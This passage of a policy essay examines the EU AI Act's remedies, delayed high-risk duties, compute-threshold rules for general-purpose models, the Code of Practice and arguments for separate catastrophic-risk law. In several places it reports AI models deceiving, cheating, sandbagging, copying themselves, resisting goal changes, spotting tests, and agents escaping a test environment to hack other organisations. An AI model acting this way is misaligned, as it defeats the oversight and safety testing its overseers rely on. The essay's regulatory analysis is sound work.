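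In 2026, the European Parliament and Council changed how rights bodies obtain documents from companies. A rights body now sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary and hand them over without undue delay. The two must also help each other. Companies gain a single point of contact, but the rights body now depends on how quickly the authority works. The rights body keeps any power it has under other laws to approach the company directly.

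Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to compensation or to the reversal of a decision. The GDPR offers stronger remedies, including compensation and the right to take both the company and an inactive regulator to court.

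Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused claimant could learn, for example, that the agent had relied on an old medical report. To overturn the refusal, they would have to use the ordinary appeal procedure under national law. EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide a similar one.

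### Whether this makes it a rights-based law

Smuha and Yeung conclude that the Act may offer only "a veneer of legal protection", largely because it relies on self-assessment. Companies that sell Annex III systems, other than certain biometric systems, can declare that their systems meet the requirements without an outside check. Public authorities mostly step in afterwards, if they have reason to suspect a problem.

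Their evidence comes from older products. They cite Larson and Jordan, who found that over two years toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent checks. Recall figures also depend on how hard the authorities look for dangerous toys. Another of their examples shows that outside checks can fail. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and about 40,000 women in France received them. A German notified body had certified the implants after auditing the company's quality system, without having to inspect the implants. An outside auditor who read only the paperwork for the benefits agent could make the same mistake.

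Critics also object to the role of the standards bodies. AI systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act, so these standards will largely determine how much protection people receive. Engineers, many of them from large companies, dominate the committees that write the standards, and few have experience of human rights law. Campaign groups may take part but often lack the time and money. A standard must also contain requirements that a tester can verify objectively, but whether an interference with a right is justified can depend on the setting. Under the GDPR, by contrast, public regulators publish guidance on vague terms, usually after consulting on a draft.

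These doubts grow because the Act is based on internal-market law, with data protection powers supporting only some rules about police use of biometrics. Smuha and Yeung think this legal basis could expose parts of the Act to legal challenge, especially those that regulate the public sector. They add that member states generally cannot fill the Act's gaps with national laws, because the Act aims to make the rules uniform. This is a serious drawback if the list of high-risk uses turns out to be incomplete, although it would be less serious for public bodies if the argument that Article 27 sets only a minimum is correct.

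The Act also leaves a gap by excluding national security, defence and military uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that this exclusion also applies to the bans in Article 5. An intelligence service could therefore use a system that the Act bans the police from using. A person under surveillance could still rely on the Convention, which has no general exclusion for national security, but would first have to find out about the surveillance.

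Pavlidis views the Act much more favourably, arguing that it uses rights as legal thresholds and triggers for action. The risk to rights helps determine whether a provider can use the opt-out. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a "serious incident", as does a death or damage to infrastructure. Authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a system that endangers rights, even if it meets the Act's technical requirements. If a company's officially supervised tests of a new system reveal a significant risk to rights that cannot be effectively reduced, authorities must suspend the tests.

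These legal consequences go beyond ordinary product-safety law, which traditionally concerns injury and damage. But they do not resolve the complaint about who decides, because unless the legislature has banned a system or a regulator intervenes, the provider judges for itself whether the system is high-risk and whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Pavlidis accepts that few deployers must assess the impact on rights, that people struggle to challenge decisions they cannot understand, and that some national authorities may be much weaker than others.

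Outside the prohibitions in Article 5, the Act is a risk-based law that counts harm to rights among the risks. It provides for transparency and public supervision, but it does not make most organisations justify an interference with rights in advance. It gives the people affected little say, and their only remedies under it are a complaint and an explanation. The Act could still protect more people than litigation does if providers are honest and regulators are active, but nobody can test that because most of the safeguards do not apply yet.

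### The Digital Omnibus and the delay

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities. Without the standards, companies would have had no agreed way to meet the requirements. The postponement also shows how much the Act depends on the standards bodies, whose slow progress helped to delay protections that the legislature had already adopted.

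| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
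| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The postponement covers Articles 6, 9, 14 and 27. Articles 77, 85 and 86 kept their original date and have applied since August 2026, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 has little practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets out how systems are classified, does not apply until December 2027.

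Systems lawfully put on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a company could keep selling an old hiring tool to new customers after December 2027. This gives companies a reason to launch early and change little, although AI products that need frequent updates may not stay exempt for long. Systems for public authorities, including the one at the benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

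Other parts of the Omnibus narrow the rules. AI in machinery falls largely under separate machinery legislation, and AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The Commission may also set aside some requirements for high-risk AI where other product laws give equal protection. The European Parliament and Council maintain that none of these changes lowers protection. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements by August 2028.

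A few changes could strengthen protection. More organisations are now allowed to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This reduces privacy somewhat, but the law requires organisations to keep the data strictly secure and delete it afterwards. The AI Office also becomes the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect premises and impose fines.

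The duties for general-purpose models were a late addition to the bill, but the delay to the high-risk duties means that some of them can be enforced before those begin. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for the most powerful models since August 2026, and the first high-risk duties begin 16 months later. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent built on one of these models to refuse claims in December 2026. The Commission can fine the model's developer for failing to deal with systemic risks, but the office has no duty under the Act to assess how the agent affects claimants' rights.

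## How the EU regulates the most advanced models

The model developer's duties in that example come from Chapter V of the AI Act, which was not part of the Commission's April 2021 proposal. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. No company would list helping to make a pathogen as a purpose of its chatbot, and even if one did, none of the eight areas in Annex III would cover that use.

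National governments were the first to try to close this gap. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, their ministers in the Council of the EU proposed applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems at a later date. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for duties on the providers of "foundation models", a near-synonym for general-purpose models. The main argument for these duties was that a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so a law that covered only the firm would burden the party least able to fix a fault.

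In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules for models would hold back European developers, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Under the compromise reached in December 2023, all providers of general-purpose models have some duties, providers of the most powerful models have more, and a voluntary code supplies most of the detail.

### What counts as a systemic risk

Three definitions in Article 3 determine which models fall into the upper tier. Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces on its page *Article 51*, defines a general-purpose AI model and excludes models used for research before their release. A model must display "significant generality" and be competent at many tasks. The definition applies however the provider markets the model, so free downloads count as well as paid services. Under the Commission's working rule, published on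 its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model qualifies if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so the level is not fixed. If a model released in 2026 can help a novice make a dangerous virus, it will still be able to do so in 2029, even though it may by then be far from the most advanced.

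Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk in a single long sentence. Its parts do different work:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". This excludes harm that a much weaker model could do just as well, such as writing an ordinary spam email.
2. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". These words reflect the Act's basis in internal-market law. A pandemic would obviously meet the condition, but the drafters had to describe even a pandemic in terms of the market.
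3. That impact may be due to the "reach" of the models, meaning how widely people and businesses use them.
4. Alternatively, it may be due to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so nobody has to wait for the harm to happen.
5. Those effects may concern public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The sentence does not rank these interests.
6. The risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

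If the benefits office misconfigures its AI agent, the errors are not a systemic risk, because they come from one deployer's mistake. A bias in the underlying model might be a systemic risk if it appears in every benefits agent built on that model and is specific to advanced capabilities. The second condition is hard to meet, since small and old models discriminate too.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the voluntary EU code of July 2025, lists six further characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. Several of them describe catastrophes well: the harm can happen faster than anyone can respond, it is difficult or impossible to reverse, and a few people can cause a disproportionate amount of it. But the characteristics only help in judging whether a risk is systemic,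 and a risk can be systemic without them.

### The compute threshold

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page provides for technical tools, including benchmarks, to identify models with high-impact capabilities. The law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and the total used to train a model is called training compute.

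Engineers estimate training compute for a standard language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often parts of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

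A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. With that much data, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative compute, including later training meant to improve the model before release. The smaller model would therefore cross the threshold if its developer used another 3.7 × 10^24 operations, about 59% of the original amount, to teach it to reason or use tools.

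The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas benchmark scores come only after training and may be incomplete even then. The legislators acknowledged in a recital (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so the AI Office can find out about a powerful model during training.

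A provider can seek to rebut the presumption by arguing from the model's capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the Commission must also publish a list of the models in the upper tier.

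### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria. The first three, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* sets out, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. The others are:

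- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
- its results on benchmarks, including its autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks
- its reach in the internal market, which is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- its number of registered end-users.

Designation makes the tier more flexible, but it is slower than the presumption because the Commission has to learn about the model, gather evidence and justify its decision. Under the presumption, the provider of a model above the threshold has to notify the Commission.

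### Efficient models and specialised models

One criticism of the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had generally been higher. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes the later stages of training and argues that international agreements based on monitoring compute now look much weaker.

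Frontier models may still fall under the EU's rules, since 10^26 is ten times the EU threshold and a model could be well under that figure and still be in the upper tier. The larger problem is that the compute needed for a given capability is falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and would fall below the EU threshold after roughly 15 months. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much faster rate, at which this would take about seven months. A critic replied that this result depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Even the slower estimate implies that a fixed threshold will soon miss some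 models with capabilities it covers today.

The legislators foresaw this, so Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when technical progress makes it necessary. The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review". As the frontier advances, more models will exceed 10^25 operations without being among the most advanced. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but the review is difficult because a higher threshold would also exclude more of the efficient models. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the set of models in the tier may also change as society adapts to more advanced AI, for instance if better defences make a given capability less dangerous.

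Replacing compute with another single number would not solve the problem either. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan finds loss useful for research but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code or solve scientific problems. A regulator relying on loss alone could miss much of what makes a model dangerous. It seems better to keep compute as an early warning and decide difficult cases by testing capabilities.

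The other criticism is that the tier could miss dangerous specialised models. ESM3, released in 2024 by the company EvolutionaryScale, generates proteins instead of text. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a tenth of the threshold, yet it designed a working fluorescent protein very different from any known in nature. Nobody has shown that ESM3 can design a weapon, but critics worry that a later model of this kind could.

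Lowering the threshold would probably not help, because a protein model does not perform a wide range of distinct tasks or generate language, so it is unlikely to be a general-purpose model. The Commission could not designate it under Annex XIII for the same reason. The Code addresses part of the danger indirectly. It treats access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of risk, so the provider of a general-purpose model would have to consider what its model could do with access to a protein model. The provider of the protein model would still have no duties under Chapter V.

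### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, so that the authorities have someone to deal with.

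*Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, marketing or use
- track and report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay
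- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The word "development" suggests that some duties begin before a model is on sale, although the exclusion for research makes this debatable. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. Until harmonised standards exist, providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Under Article 55, a provider that uses neither the Code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

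### How the Code of Practice works

The Code has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, cover the duties of all providers. The third, on safety and security, covers only models with systemic risk. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the Code using comments from companies, campaigners and governments.

A company that signs the chapter must first write a framework for managing systemic risk and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. During development, it must run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, for example each time training compute reaches a certain level. Before it puts the model on the market, it must complete a full assessment with five main stages.

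**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory must assess four specified risks, whatever it thinks of its own model:

1. *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm*, including making it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons.
2. *Loss of control*, for instance because a model deceives people, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
3. *Cyber offence*, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
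4. *Harmful manipulation*, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The company must also look for other systemic risks in the five areas that Article 3(65) protects, which include fundamental rights. It has more discretion over these risks, because it decides whether a particular one, such as discrimination, meets the definition of systemic risk. The place of fundamental rights in the Code was disputed at length during drafting.

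To analyse each risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, maps how harm could occur and estimates how likely and severe it would be. For biological weapons, this might include an experiment to see whether novices with the model do better on relevant laboratory tasks than novices without it. The testers must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, must match the skills of likely attackers, and must try to detect whether the model is deliberately underperforming. The drafters consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations.

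Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the company searches early and cannot find anyone qualified, or the new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as that reference without having gone through the full assessment, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The second exception should matter little at the frontier, because the new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks.

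The final estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate". This flexibility is sensible, since nobody can calculate a reliable probability for an event that has never happened. But it makes companies' estimates hard to compare, because two companies may label the same level of risk differently.

The company sets its own criteria for deciding whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based at least on the model's capabilities, including one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain how the tiers keep the risk acceptable, and must leave a safety margin for faulty tests, failed safeguards and later improvements to the model. The company may go ahead only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

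The Code does not specify how much risk is too much. For instance, it sets no maximum probability of a mass-casualty attack and lists no capability that would automatically keep a model off the market. Suppose one company decides its model is too dangerous if it gives useful help to a person with a biology degree, and another only if it gives such help to a person with no training. Both may have defined measurable risk tiers and justified them at length, but they accept different levels of danger on behalf of the same public. Providers of high-risk systems have similar discretion under Article 9, but the worst outcome there is usually less severe.

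One reason to leave the criteria open is that researchers are still working out how to measure these capabilities, so a limit set in 2025 might already be useless. The companies also know their models better than anyone else, which is a good reason to let them propose the criteria. It is a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger other people should bear, because that is a question of values as much as engineering. The drafters list public consultation as one way a company may gather information, but they don't require it.

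If the risks are too high, the company must reduce them and repeat the assessment. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users type, or give access only to vetted customers. It must also protect the model's parameters from theft. At a minimum, it must design its defences against insiders and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Some of these measures affect users' rights, especially monitoring, which may mean scanning private conversations. The drafters suggest privacy-preserving methods for collecting data on how people use a model, but they do not require a proportionality test for each safeguard.

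**Reporting.** By the time the model goes on the market, the company must give the AI Office a report with its test results, its safeguards and a detailed explanation of why it considers the risks acceptable. A company that the AI Office believes is acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. The company does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. It has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

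The procedure still has clear advantages over human rights litigation and ordinary product-safety law. It makes companies look for grave harm before there is a victim, and it covers what a model can do as well as what it is meant to do. The drafters also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of complete scientific data is not a reason to ignore a risk.

### Reporting serious incidents

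Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on what happened:

| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or the model copying itself out |
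| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved in the incident. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

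A company has longer to report a death than a stolen model. The shortest deadlines apply to events that could quickly cause much more harm, such as a power failure or the theft of a model by criminals. A death caused by bad medical advice is no less serious, but it may take longer to investigate, and the harm is less likely to spread. Breaches of fundamental rights have the longest deadline, which is understandable for bias in a hiring tool but slow if a model has just exposed the private messages of thousands of people.

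### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not among the first signatories. Before enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission wrote that most of the relevant providers had signed.

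Article 55 applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. If Meta, which has not signed, sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has the same legal duties as OpenAI, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing gives a company a more predictable way to show that it complies, and the Commission takes a signatory's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

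### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties against any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission has four main powers.

The European Commission's *Article 91* page sets out the AI Office's power to demand documents and other information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the office cannot otherwise tell what a model can do or how the company trained it.

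If the documents are not enough, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes further, allowing the Commission to request the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also prevent the company from watching the tests by making it switch off logging. These powers are a considerable strength, because an inspector who could use only the public version of a chatbot would learn little about how it behaves without its safeguards.

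The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out the measures the Commission can then request. The Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article's paragraph on complying with earlier duties names Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55. The omission probably matters little, since the Commission can still use its other powers against a provider that neglects systemic risk. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act.

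Finally, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure.

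The company has the right to see the evidence against it, to take at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and to ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission that its provider has broken the rules, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). People whom the model might harm have no equivalent channel, so a claimant whom the benefits office's agent refused could not complain this way, although the office's software supplier could.

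These powers could be a check on companies that set lax acceptance criteria. The Commission could test a model, conclude that its provider had accepted too much risk, and demand stronger safeguards or a recall. But it would have to justify that conclusion with no official limit to cite, and the company could reply that it had followed the Code, defined its tiers and explained its reasons. A few published minimum standards, for example on help with biological weapons, would make the Commission's case much easier to argue.

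The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. This may work well with companies that want to cooperate. Formal action may be close for two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing their answers about AI agents that had hacked other organisations, and it could open investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

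## The case for a separate law on catastrophic risk

The EU uses one law to address both biased hiring tools and engineered pandemics. Some AI safety researchers and lawyers want separate rules, and often a separate regulator, only for the most powerful models and the worst harms they could cause. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, argues that existing initiatives cover discrete problems such as privacy and consumer safety but not the threat to humanity's existence. This is not quite fair to the EU, whose Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

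Yoshua Bengio, who helped to draft that Code, is among the best-known supporters of a dedicated regulator. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he distinguishes three kinds of catastrophic risk: weak actors causing chaos, strong actors concentrating power, and AI systems escaping human control. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview from the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that frontier models now showed early signs of deception and cheating. The report provides evidence for a separate law but, as Australia's Department of Industry notes in *International AI safety report 2026*, it makes no policy recommendations.

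Most supporters of this position write about American tort law or the design of regulators, and few discuss human rights directly. But their points combine into an argument against relying on rights law, with four premises:

1. A rights claim needs an identifiable victim and an infringement that someone can trace to its cause.
2. Courts act mostly after harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.
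3. Rules that classify AI by its use miss dangers that lie in what a model can do.
4. Preventing catastrophe takes technical evaluators and security experts more than rights bodies.

### Victims and causes

If a company releases a model that slightly raises everyone's chance of dying in a pandemic, it is hard to say who should sue, because nobody is affected more than anyone else. The judges in *Bridges* refused to multiply a negligible intrusion by the number of people affected, and the same reasoning would count against a claimant here.

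Causes are also hard to trace. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill summary from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few laboratories hold the evidence about design, training and safety. That argument concerns compensation after a disaster, and someone who sued before one happened would have even less evidence to show a court.

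All this is true of lawsuits, but a legislature can protect rights without waiting for a claimant. Access Now's compulsory impact assessment would apply before anyone had suffered harm, and under HUDERIA, a team works out who might be hurt and how badly. The Strasbourg court has also required states to protect people from environmental hazards, which often affect many people at once and can have effects that are hard to prove. The premise therefore shows that individual litigation is a poor safeguard against catastrophe, but not that every rights-based rule is.

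The blog essay *The right to protection from catastrophic AI risk* tries to add this missing right to a proposed AI bill of rights. It declares a right to "a long-term future of human flourishing" and then assigns work to leading safety researchers and American regulators. Declaring such a right is easy, but someone still has to find out which models are dangerous.

### Acting before the harm

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* extends the point about timing to human extinction, after which nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Even a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance.

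The threat of damages can still give developers a reason to adopt safer practices before harm occurs, as Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue in Lawfare. They see this as one mechanism among several. Gabriel Weil would give it a larger role because developers create risks of harm that would fall mostly on other people, such as the risk of helping terrorists build a bioweapon. Economists call this a negative externality. Kolt (2024) adds that competition pushes laboratories to build the most capable systems whatever the consequences for society. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a company could not necessarily defend itself by showing that its rivals were just as careless, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice.

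The Future of Life Institute's bill would remove the need to prove carelessness at all. It would make frontier developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who use explosives, if a model caused any of the following in a single event or over 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

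A developer that published a model's parameters would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions. Contracts that made smaller firms cover a frontier developer's losses would be void. The Future of Life Institute expects these rules to make companies improve their models before release.

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would miss a dangerous model that took less compute to train. Like any law that relies on damages, it also gives a company no extra reason to prevent harm beyond what the company could pay for. A company with assets and insurance worth $50 billion loses the same $50 billion whether its model causes $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion.

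Human rights law has preventive tools besides impact assessments. National courts can grant injunctions, and the Strasbourg court can order interim measures when someone faces imminent and irreparable harm. But a judge can stop a release only if someone learns of the danger in time, and the company usually holds the test results, so courts depend on another institution to obtain the facts first. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggest disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect outside researchers who look for faults. These would help any court or regulator, whether enforcing rights law or a separate statute.

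### Uses and capabilities

The premise about capabilities is much harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a tendency to deceive people would probably develop while a company was training the model. The model's users could hardly detect this tendency, let alone correct it. Regulating users makes little sense if the danger is that the model might blackmail them. To regulate by use, legislators would also have to predict the important uses of a technology that may create entirely new kinds of scientific and military activity.

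Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based law is HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have applied a form of civil rights law to AI, requiring impact assessments and risk plans for systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, credit or healthcare. They feared that an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. But the bill would have done little about a model that deceived its own developer.

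Events in 2026 supported the case for a separate law. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). Such accidents can happen before anyone uses the product, so a list of high-risk uses is a poor way to prevent them.

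This is a good objection to Annex III but a weaker objection to protecting rights. Chapter V of the AI Act already regulates models by capability, and fundamental rights are among the interests it protects. Rights campaigners had also criticised lists of dangerous uses.

Regulating models has its own difficulties. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better when it used more computing power to answer each question, an improvement that a limit on training compute does not capture. The smaller o3-mini, which probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, matched o1 in mathematics and coding. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Some risks do not come from a model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging a safety system. If the law applied only to models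 with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. In their illustration, the law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced AI. It could then deal with the company's security, staff and internal use of models as well as its products. It would miss a smaller company that matched the leaders while spending less than that.

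A law limited to catastrophic risk can also miss lesser incidents that would give regulators a chance to prevent a catastrophe. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, observes that American lawmakers had not dealt with serious incidents in testing and training that, like the agents' break-ins, do not pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face would have triggered the Future of Life Institute's bill only if it had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or met one of the other thresholds. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, since it includes a single death or a breach of rights law. But it refers to a malfunctioning AI system, so it is open to argument whether it covers a model still in testing. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recommends interpreting the reporting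 duty according to its purpose, so that regulators hear about such cases.

### Evaluators and rights bodies

Fortune (2026) reported in April that Bengio wanted a body similar to the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the development and deployment of advanced AI. Equality bodies lack the staff and equipment to test whether a model can help someone make a virus. Bengio told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that general regulators lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. He recommended making developers pay for independent auditors or insurers to evaluate them.

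Even specialists find the work difficult. Some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the International AI Safety Report's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by AAP. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, lists questions researchers must settle before they can agree on how to manage the risks. The research organisation GovAI has been developing ways for outsiders to check whether companies keep their safety commitments.

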